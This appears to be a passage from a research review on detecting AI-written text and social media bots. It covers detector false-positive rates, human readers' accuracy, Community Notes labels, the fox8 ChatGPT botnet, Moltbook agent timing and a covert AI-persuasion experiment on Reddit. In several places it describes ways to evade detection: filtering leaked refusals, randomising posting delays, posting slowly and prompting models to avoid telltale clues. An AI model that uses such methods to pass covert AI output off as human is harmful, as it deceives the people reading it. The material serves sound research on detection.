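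*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant submitted at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The researchers treated the essays from 2020, 2021 and 2022 as human because the 2022 deadline fell one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They ran GPTZero's model 3.9 and Pangram 3.1. Both detectors return "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero adds a confidence level.

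| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020 to 2022 | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% to 0.4% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

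Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised Pangram's error rate at least tenfold. A "mixed" verdict is wrong for an essay written without AI, but it is a milder mistake than an "AI" verdict, and merging the two hides that difference.

Under the strict rule, GPTZero's flags on applicants' essays are informative, unlike the Reddit flags audited the same way. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT and from 56.1% of applicants in 2025. False positives alone could explain that increase only if their rate had risen about seventyfold. Isley and colleagues could not measure how much AI text GPTZero missed, so they treat the 56.1% as a likely underestimate. They chose the strict rules because these had false-positive rates under 1% on the old essays, so the published false-positive rates are slightly too low.

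The applicant column matters for labeling whole accounts. If Pangram's mistakes fell on essays at random, a rate of 1.4% per essay would mean that 6.8% of people with five essays had at least one flagged. The actual figure in 2020 was 6.3%, so the mistakes were spread over many applicants rather than concentrated among a few with a particular writing style. With random mistakes at the same rate, 76% of human accounts with 100 posts would have at least one flagged post. A rule such as "any account with a flagged post uses AI" would therefore mislabel most of these accounts, even with a detector that is right about 98.6% of human posts.

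Date-based labels can be unreliable. Pangram's combined "AI" or "mixed" rate for applicants rose from 6.3% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2022, too large a change to be chance. Language models were available before ChatGPT, and some applicants may already have used AI writing tools, in which case some of the "false positives" from 2022 were correct. An earlier cut-off avoids this problem but makes the human texts older. Stripping leftover headers, formatting and essay questions from the files also changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else.

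The results on essays don't show how well commercial detectors work on posts, because the essays are long, formal and polished, while the Reddit comments could be as short as 51 tokens. The controlled tests by Jabarian and Imas and in *Synthetic Sources?* included too few short or informal human texts to answer the question. Running the current commercial detectors on Dutta and colleagues' 2019 comments would answer it directly, and would take little work because the comments are already public.

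### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that detectors flagged English text by non-native speakers as AI-written more often than text by native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) links this to the smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences and greater repetition common in non-native writing, which tend to make text predictable. The finding shaped the debate about detectors in schools, and Mikros lists high false-positive rates for non-native writers among the reasons courts might doubt detector evidence.

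Isley and colleagues found no such gap with current tools. Among the essays from before ChatGPT, GPTZero's false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test such as TOEFL. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Judging from the published error margins, the strict rule flagged only about 30 applicants in those three years, so only a large gap would have shown up. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also write better English than many people who post in a second language.

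Park and colleagues studied 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and as corrected by a native-speaking editor. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers, and 104,752 of them dated from 2018 to 2022. The researchers ran 13 detectors on them, all free research tools. False-positive rates on the original versions ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log Rank.

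That range is due in large part to how they set the thresholds. They converted every detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and labeled anything above 0.5 as AI. For the simplest test, which uses average token probability, this meant flagging any text with a perplexity below about 148. The average manuscript's perplexity was around 20, so nearly every text was labeled as AI.

The 0.0% for Binoculars may also be misleading. A low Binoculars ratio indicates AI writing, but the conversion formula that Park and colleagues print flags only ratios above 1. The average score they report corresponds to a ratio of about 0.91, very close to the usual threshold of 0.901. Unless they inverted the ratio first, Binoculars used in the normal way might have flagged a large share of these manuscripts. Park and colleagues also warn that the absolute rates depend on the thresholds.

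Comparing each document before and after human editing is more trustworthy, because the author, topic and threshold stay the same. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Other tables in the paper give somewhat different rates for the same period, but the direction is the same. Heavier editing mostly produced larger shifts. If someone asks a friend to fix their English before posting, the post could therefore become more or less likely to be labeled "AI", depending on the detector, even though no AI was involved.

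The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether detectors make more errors on text by non-native writers. It also includes no commercial detectors or short texts. Nobody has tested current detectors on a large set of old posts by people whose first language is known, and a researcher who studies a multilingual platform would have to do that first.

### What a false label costs the writer

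The harm from a wrong label depends on what the platform does with it. LinkedIn has explained its policy in the most detail. Its executive editor, Laura Lorenzetti, told *Entrepreneur* (*LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop — and AI Comments*) that the company limits the reach of posts it considers "AI slop", often to the author's direct contacts, rather than deleting them. LinkedIn says it objects to posts without original insight, not to the use of AI tools. To train its classifier, human editors mark thousands of posts as generic or original, and several people usually review each post.

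LinkedIn's classifier therefore looks for something other than AI authorship. A dull post written by hand can lose readers, while a chatbot's text with an interesting idea in it may not. Under LinkedIn's definition, the first case isn't an error, but the person who wrote the post may disagree, because people call what the classifier targets "AI slop". Style and origin are also hard to separate in practice. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* reports that LinkedIn also targets posts with obvious signs of AI wording, such as the "it's not X, it's Y" construction, which people used long before chatbots did.

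LinkedIn claims that in early tests it correctly identified generic posts 94% of the time, but The Decoder notes that the company has released no data that outsiders could check, and that nobody knows how often it flags legitimate posts. The 94% figure covers only generic posts, so it is compatible with very different error rates on the rest. If 4,000 of 10,000 posts are generic, wrongly flagging 1% of the others would hold back 60 legitimate posts, and wrongly flagging 10% would hold back 600. LinkedIn could run its classifier on posts from 2018 to estimate how many people it would penalise for writing that no AI produced. This test would not show how often the classifier mistakes original posts for generic ones, since plenty of human posts from 2018 were generic.

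Users also help label posts. In July 2026 LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button, which more than a million people clicked in its first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). The company says that views of posts it classifies as slop fell by 40% compared with a few weeks earlier. The drop shows that the classifier and the button affect whose posts get read, but not that the posts that lost readers were classified correctly. TechCentral.ie reports that LinkedIn won't explain exactly how reports affect a post's reach.

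If enough people report a LinkedIn post, its author can see the message "Some members told us this post seems like AI" on the post's statistics page, according to TweakTown. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, described this as helpful feedback and said he was "increasingly conscious of how to not sound like AI". So even people who never use AI may change how they write to avoid the label. LinkedIn's own software may also have produced the wording of some of the posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that until this summer LinkedIn offered a button that rewrote users' drafts, and that it is now replacing the button with a proofreading tool meant to keep the writer's voice.

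A wrong label can do more harm on Reddit. 404 Media reports that the company has worked to delete AI-generated posts and ban accounts that spam, and that most of its volunteer moderators strongly oppose AI content. If a moderator mistakes a person's post for AI, that person can lose the post and its replies.

Suspicion of AI use can hurt a writer even when no software is involved. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each for quality on a six-point scale, and to say how likely AI was to have written them. Each step towards "very likely AI" went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, or about half a point between the least and most suspected essays, after adjusting for the applicant's background, an automated quality score and GPTZero's label. GPTZero's label made no measurable difference to the ratings, so a person whom the officers wrongly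 suspected was probably marked down about as much as someone who had used AI. Some of the gap may reflect dull writing, which could both lower a rating and raise suspicion, and which the automated score might not fully capture.

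## People as judges of authorship

Researchers often check a detector by comparing its labels with human readers' labels for the same texts. In published tests, readers range from almost always right to no better than chance, depending on who they are, how long the texts are and how the AI text was made.

### Readers who write with AI

The best human results come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired freelancers through Upwork to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a similar length.

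Five annotators first judged whether each of 60 articles was written by a person or by AI. Four never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. These four labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones, which amounts to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes.

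Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth annotator. They recruited ten writers and editors who often used language models and gave them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where four scored 90% or more. Those four and the original annotator became the "experts". The other six recruits did not qualify, so frequent use of language models was not enough to make someone an expert.

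On the first 60 articles, the experts caught 93% of the AI texts and flagged about 3% of the human ones. Part of their lead over the first group comes from selection, because they qualified through their scores on those same articles. The four later sets, with 240 new articles, are a fairer test. Their AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, from OpenAI's o1-pro, and from o1-pro with instructions to avoid the clues the experts had listed. The table covers all 300 articles.

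| Judge | Plain GPT-4o articles caught | Disguised o1-pro articles caught | All AI articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Average single expert | 93% | 74% | 87% | 5.6% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 47% | 85% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 7% | 67% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the experts' clues | 100% | 3% | 78% | 11% |

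The experts' vote made one mistake in 300 articles, missing a text written by o1-pro. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, while Pangram flagged three, but that difference is too small to show that the experts' false-positive rate is lower. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, did worst on human texts and almost never caught disguised AI texts. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the strongest models of late 2026 do far better on long documents.

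Individual experts were much less reliable than the vote. One flagged 9 of 30 human articles in the Claude set. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the disguised ones. Voting helps when readers make different mistakes. If five readers each wrongly flag 5.6% of human articles, independently, at least three will flag the same human article only about 0.16% of the time.

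Each expert favoured different clues, which may explain why their mistakes differed. Overall, they mentioned vocabulary most often (in 53% of explanations), then sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%) and originality (24%). One looked for invented names such as "Emily" or "Sarah", at least one of which appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of Claude's. Another asked whether the quotations sounded like real speech. The four weaker readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought correct grammar pointed to a human author, although the human articles had more errors.

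These results concern articles, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. The human articles averaged about 740 words, while an 18-word post has no invented experts, quotations or conclusion to examine. In a pilot with stories from a Reddit writing forum, the weaker readers caught 63% of the AI stories, slightly more than with articles, but largely because people on Reddit wrote "u" for "you" and used capitals, which the model had not been prompted to do. A reader who relied on that clue would miss AI posts whose author had asked for a casual style.

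### Cues that mislead ordinary readers

Before ChatGPT's release, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, 2022) ran six experiments on texts much closer to posts in length and tone. Their 4,600 participants read self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, freelancers and users of the dating site OkCupid, mixed with AI versions generated by GPT-2 and GPT-3 models trained further on real profiles from the same sites. The Airbnb texts were 30 to 60 words long, and the freelancers' were 60 to 90.

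In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor feedback after each answer helped. Jakesch and colleagues also compared the features that made readers suspect AI with the features AI profiles actually had. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with AI authorship, and one below 1 means it was associated with human authorship.

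| Feature of the profile | Readers' suspicion of AI | Actual AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Unusual word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |

Readers were right about nonsense and repetition but gave them too little weight, and they linked the last three features to the wrong kind of author. They also took the first person and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these were about equally common in human and AI profiles. A separate group was asked only whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, and their answers were enough to classify 58.8% of the profiles correctly. Asking people about a specific feature therefore worked better than asking them who wrote the text.

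Predictable mistakes are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict readers' judgements and used it to pick the AI profiles that would seem most human. Readers called 66% of these human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written. A detector that correctly flagged the selected profiles would score poorly if researchers treated those readers' judgements as the correct labels.

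These models are long out of date, but untrained readers have not clearly improved since. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants gave news texts from each of six AI models nearly the same scores as human-written ones. In a study by Dawkins and colleagues, 250 people judging tweets did little better than chance when the model that wrote the AI tweets had been adapted to the platform.

The newest test on real posts is *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026). Joos and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Gemma 3, refine six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 LinkedIn users read one original and three AI-edited posts. Participants were right 49% of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance. That figure depends heavily on the mix of posts, because someone who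 always answered "AI" would have scored 75%. Participants labelled 43% of the edited posts and 22% of the originals as AI, so they did notice some difference, although with only six originals it may have been peculiar to one or two posts.

Such readers' judgments would still make poor reference labels. If 5% of 10,000 posts were AI-edited, these readers would flag about 215 of the 500 edited posts and 2,130 of the other 9,500, so only 9% of their flags would be right.

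Training helps in some settings. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65% of the time, and the others 55%. Without feedback, people did worse than chance when they were most confident, so researchers can't make untrained people's labels reliable by keeping only the confident ones. Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit from feedback, possibly because their models imitated the sites' own users and their readers saw one text at a time.

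### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers who use human labels usually have several people label the same texts and report how well they agree. The common measure is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, although people often read it that way.

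Coders can agree with each other without being accurate. Suppose three coders all believe that the construction "it's not X, it's Y" is a sign of AI writing. They label a post "AI" 95% of the time when it contains the construction and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that the construction appears in half of the AI posts and half of the human ones. Any two coders then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of posts. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81, which is almost perfect agreement on the usual scale. But each coder is right only 50% of the time, because the construction is equally common in AI and human posts. A majority vote doesn't help, because it follows the shared belief in 99% of posts.

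Jakesch and colleagues found that readers were right only about half the time but agreed with one another slightly more than chance could explain (kappa = 0.07). They concluded that readers shared mistaken cues. Today's readers may agree more, since lists of supposed AI phrases now circulate widely. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean a group is inaccurate, because people who watch for different valid clues, like the five experts, can disagree often and still vote correctly.

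### Community Notes as a source of labels

Some studies take their labels from Community Notes, a feature of X in which volunteers attach explanations to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Volunteers sometimes write in a note that a post is AI-generated, so the notes seem to provide thousands of free human labels.

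Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, used notes in this way for 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. They gave the language model Gemma 3 only the text of each helpful note, not the post itself, and asked whether it expected the post to contain AI-generated content. They counted a post as AI-generated if the model answered yes for at least one note, and 6,024 posts (7.3%) met this criterion.

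To check the label, three trained coders looked at 100 pairs of posts and chose the post in each pair that seemed more likely to be AI-generated. Their choices matched Gemma's labels 92% of the time (kappa = 0.85). The meaning of this match depends on what the coders saw. If they could read the notes, it shows that Gemma classified the notes accurately. If they saw only the posts, it shows that posts whose notes mention AI also look AI-generated to coders. The note writers may have judged posts by the same appearance, so the match could reflect a shared stereotype. Either way, nobody compared the labels with a record of how the posts were made.

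Choosing between two posts is also easier than labelling one. A score of 92% on pairs corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. In the earlier worked example, an AUROC of 0.92 meant catching only 37% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The coders could therefore match the model on 92% of pairs and still often disagree with it about single posts.

The labels are of little use for studying wording, because Drolsbach and colleagues count AI content in any medium, and 87% of the posts they labelled AI-generated had an image or video attached. At most about 760 posts had no media attached, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. Note writers can often find solid evidence about an image, such as the original photograph or a satellite picture of the place it supposedly shows, but they rarely have comparable evidence that AI wrote a sentence.

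Notes also miss some AI-generated posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images did not mention AI, so a label that relies on the note mentioning AI would miss those images. Posts that mislead nobody get no helpful correction, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Community Notes are no longer purely human judgements. Chrysidis and colleagues found that contributors increasingly support their notes with links to answers from ChatGPT or Grok, X's own chatbot, so a label may be a language model's verdict that a person has passed on. Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. One of them, built by the Community Notes team, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter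 and colleagues, 2026). Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones. People's ratings still decide which notes appear, but researchers who use recent notes to test how well a language model judges authorship may be comparing one model's opinion with another's. The data of Drolsbach and colleagues end before X introduced AI writers.

### When human labels are usable

Human labels can serve as a reference when the readers have shown that they can tell AI writing from human writing on texts of known origin. These texts need to resemble the ones the readers will label in length, language, platform and kind of AI use. Russell and colleagues' experts meet this condition for American magazine and news articles written by 2024 models, but their record is little evidence of how well they would label tweets from an adapted model or lightly edited LinkedIn posts.

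Choosing good readers takes a much smaller test than measuring their error rates. An annotator who flags none of the 30 human articles in a 60-article test could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 human texts without a mistake. Researchers also need to repeat the test when new models come out, as the expert who failed on o1-pro shows. They also need to hide the detector's verdict from readers, which is impossible when readers hand-check accounts that a detector has already flagged.

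Human labeling is expensive enough that studies can usually apply it only to samples. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article. At that rate, having five readers label each of 1,000 articles would cost $10,000, while labeling 1,000 documents of similar length with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $13. Readers are worth the extra money mainly when a study needs reference labels that don't come from another model. For posts under 50 words, none of these studies has found readers, trained or not, whose labels are accurate enough for that purpose.

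## Accounts whose machine origin was known from other evidence

Sometimes evidence other than writing style shows who was behind a set of posts. An operator may forget to delete a chatbot's refusal, hundreds of accounts may promote the same obscure website, or researchers may admit that a program wrote their comments. These cases are rare, but they show how detectors and readers handle posts that people made with language models, using their own prompts and for their own purposes. The evidence often identifies who ran an account but not who or what wrote each post.

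### How a chatbot's refusals exposed a botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied a group of automated Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT usually replied that it could not comply "as an AI language model", and programs that didn't filter its replies posted them. Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

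The phrase was poor evidence by itself. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. Among the bot-like accounts, they noticed repeated links to three websites, including fox8.news, which has no connection to the real news site fox8.com. They found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the three and called the group the fox8 botnet.

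Several other clues suggested that a single operator ran the accounts. The three websites shared an IP address and had been registered within two days of each other. Many accounts posted selfies copied from elsewhere. Each fox8 account had about 14 followers inside the group, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary widely. Pairs of fox8 accounts were about twelve times as likely to exchange replies as pairs of other accounts that had posted the phrase.

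This is strong evidence that the accounts belonged together, but weaker evidence that a model wrote any particular tweet. Yang and Menczer are confident that ChatGPT wrote the 1,205 recent tweets that revealed the use of a model, but say they can't guarantee it wrote the rest. The sample also favours careless operators, because all 1,140 accounts came from the 9,112 that had posted the phrase. The search missed any bot that never posted it, and the operators could have hidden the whole network with a simple keyword filter.

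### Why the usual tools missed it

Botometer, a widely used tool for finding Twitter bots, scores accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections. At a threshold of 2.5, it caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its training data predated ChatGPT, and each account looked ordinary by itself. Most were over seven years old and posted a balanced mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Suspicious patterns appeared only when Yang and Menczer compared the accounts with one another.

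Yang and Menczer also tried two text detectors, GPTZero and the classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023. Both needed more text than a tweet contains, so they joined each account's tweets together. OpenAI's classifier gave most of the joined texts scores near zero, meaning "human", even though pooling should in theory make detection easier. GPTZero's scores were near zero throughout, even for the tweets in which the model identified itself as an AI.

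Yang and Menczer suspect that joining tweets written at different times caused errors in OpenAI's classifier. They bypassed its length limit to run it on single tweets, then averaged the scores for each account, which worked better. The average was 57.7 for the fox8 accounts and 48.6 for 1,140 human accounts, whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT.

### How an F1 score of 0.84 collapsed

A threshold of 52.7 on this average gave the best F1 score, 0.84, compared with 0.67 for flagging every account in a half-and-half collection. Yang and Menczer then applied the threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts from May 2023 and flagged 815 (41%). When they examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious, and they couldn't definitely attribute even those accounts' tweets to a language model.

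The published averages already pointed to this problem. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 for the fox8 accounts and 9.7 for the human accounts, so many people scored as high as the bots. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a threshold of 52.7 catches 97% of the bots and wrongly flags 34% of the humans, which gives an F1 score of 0.84, the same as the reported one. The table shows what these rates imply when bots are rare.

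| | Balanced test set | Random accounts, if 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2,280 | 1,986 |
| Bots flagged | 1,109 | 19 |
| Humans flagged | 383 | 661 |
| Flags that are right | 74% | 3% |

Low prevalence therefore explains most of the collapse, and very short posts explain much of the rest. Of the random accounts, 717 had fewer than four usable tweets, so one odd score could determine an account's average. The classifier gave "thank you" and "amen" scores above 60, higher than the average bot's score. Random accounts with at least four usable tweets did not score significantly differently from the older human accounts.

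Checking the highest scorers was also a poor way to look for bots. The fox8 accounts' scores clustered around 57.7, while human scores spread widely in both directions. On the same bell curves, an account would need a score of about 60 to make the top 250, and only about a fifth of fox8 accounts would reach it. The hand check shows that very high scores were mostly noise, but it gives little evidence about whether the other 565 flagged accounts included bots.

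### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, presents every account as an AI agent, so researchers want to know which posts had a person behind them. Some studies accept the platform's description. For example, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 122,438 posts from Moltbook's first days to describe what agents discuss and how they interact. But according to Li, who ran the separate study of posting times, security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time.

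Li's method uses the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. It is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and about 1 for one that posts at random moments. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, which left 29.9% of the accounts measured in between. The method could not classify the 82% of accounts on the platform that had fewer than five posts.

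The measure can go wrong even if no person intervenes. An agent decides at each wake-up whether to post, and one that posts at a random half of its wake-ups has a coefficient of 0.71. An interruption has a larger effect, as these calculated examples show.

| Hypothetical account | Coefficient of variation | Class under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
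| Posts at a random half of its wake-ups | 0.71 | Mixed |
| Posts at every wake-up for ten days, with a 44-hour outage | 1.1 | Human-influenced |
| The same, with a 68-hour outage | 1.6 | Human-influenced |

Low coefficients don't prove that an agent was following Moltbook's usual schedule either. Li's autonomous accounts published a median of 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time can publish only six. Their owners may have chosen a faster schedule, or some accounts may have been ordinary scripts.

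### The outage as a test

The main support for Li's method comes from an outage. After a security breach on 31 January, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand before the agents could post again. Li reasoned that people who were actively steering their agents would notice and return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

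There are several problems with this test:

- **Every agent needed a person to reconnect it.** A fast return shows that an owner was paying attention, which is not the same as telling the agent what to post.
- **Li also reports something close to the opposite.** From 3 to 6 February, just after the restart, 47.9% of accounts counted as autonomous, up from 9.2% before the outage. Li explains this by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did, which contradicts the account of the token reset.
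- **The outage itself may have made accounts look irregular.** Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but not the gap that the outage caused. A perfectly regular agent that posted both before and after it could therefore count as human-influenced, as in the table. New accounts, and time windows that start after the restart, don't contain the gap. This could explain both of Li's results without any human steering.
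- **The length of the outage is uncertain.** Li gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li says that the study was done in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and that errors may remain.

Very regular posting is still decent evidence that software was running an account on a schedule. The claim that people influenced 54.8% of the classified accounts has much weaker support. To test it, researchers would need accounts whose owners had recorded when they intervened.

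Li also uses timing to argue that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of AI consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None of the six themes Li traced started with an account classed as autonomous, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the accounts that started them. Because only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time. The themes also became less common after the restart, by factors of 1.6 to 7.2, which fits either human promotion or people and agents losing interest in a joke.

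### Timing as evidence of coordination

Timing is much better evidence that accounts were working together. Four Moltbook accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. People working independently would be very unlikely to comment so close together on hundreds of posts.

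The four accounts would have been harder to identify from their wording than from their timing. Li measured how similar each account's comments were in meaning, and these accounts' comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, so a researcher looking for copied text could have missed the operation. But the timing doesn't show whether a language model or a person wrote the comments, because a script can post either kind of text.

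*When Agents Talk* reports two spam campaigns on Moltbook, which together peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. The platform required agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but people could solve it themselves or have a language model do it, then post through their own programs. A burst like this is almost certainly automated, but an operator can avoid detection by posting more slowly.

### Instructions given in advance

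Posting times can only reveal a person who intervenes after an agent has started running, but owners can also steer an agent beforehand through its configuration files. According to *When Agents Talk*, a June 2026 paper, SOUL.md sets out an agent's beliefs and personality, while HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md help define when it posts and what it carries over between sessions. The paper calls this "delegated agency" because the agent follows a person's instructions but also reacts to what it reads on the platform.

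Suppose an owner writes a file telling an agent to praise a cryptocurrency every four hours. Li's method would class the account as autonomous because its posts are regularly timed, even though a person chose the message. If another owner told an agent to post on any topic at irregular times during the day, the account would look human-influenced, even though the model chose both the topic and the words.

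Both owners' posts are AI-generated text. A Moltbook post is human-written only if a person supplied its wording, and timing can't separate those posts from ones that a person merely prompted. Li's 54.8% is therefore not an estimate of how much of Moltbook people wrote. Anyone training a detector on Moltbook posts would need to know how much people wrote, and none of these studies provides that figure.

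*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* avoids this problem by limiting its claims to agent-like text. The paper used a language model to find posts from April and May 2026 written on behalf of AI agents as a group, checking for features such as "we agents", a claim of shared experience, or a statement about what agents are owed. The limit is sound, but the label "agent-like" doesn't show that an agent wrote a post, since a person pretending to be an agent would probably write "we agents" too.

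Even the narrower label was hard to apply. A second language model agreed with the first on only 19 of 50 posts that the first had labeled as strong claims of group identity. Two of the 227 accounts examined produced 44% of the claims. The paper warns that one program may run several personas, so counting accounts may overstate the number of independent writers. A study that treated each Moltbook account as a separate agent could mistake posts shaped by one owner's configuration file for a widespread opinion among AIs.

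### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich created a clearer case between November 2024 and March 2025. They ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users, where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

1. A model selected posts that it could answer without knowledge of events after 2023.
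2. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies. Some had only the post to work from, and some also had the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's history. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds in the community.
3. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
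4. An account posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours.

A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, but the team told the moderators that its members had not written any of the comments. Their machine origin is therefore about as certain as it can be outside a laboratory. The random delay would have made it harder to identify the accounts as automated from their timing.

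### Did anyone notice?

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that users never raised concerns during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. The researchers take this as confirmation that people struggle to tell AI comments from human ones. The claim comes from the team that ran the accounts, and it covers only suspicions that people voiced. The community's rules may also have discouraged people from voicing them. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the post that told users about the experiment, the CMV Mod Team (2025) explained that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts there.

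Users also had little reason to be suspicious. People in detection experiments know that some of the texts are AI-written, whereas these users thought they were reading an ordinary discussion. Their silence doesn't show how well they would have done if someone had asked them to identify AI-written posts.

The moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said neither the moderators nor the company had known about it beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

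Reddit had nevertheless acted against most of the accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that, according to the researchers, 21 of the 34 accounts they launched were shadow-banned within two weeks, which means other users couldn't see their posts. The other 13 kept posting for months. The moderators say only that Reddit removed accounts for breaking its terms of service. Reddit may have reacted to signs common to many kinds of spam account, so the bans aren't evidence that it recognized AI writing.

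Those 13 accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in total, or about 0.2% of the community's roughly 7,000. Suppose the moderators had scanned every comment with a detector that caught all the AI ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones. On a day with 14 AI comments, they would have had 14 correct flags and about 70 false ones. To find the accounts, they would have had to notice that the same 13 were flagged repeatedly.

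### The comments as test material

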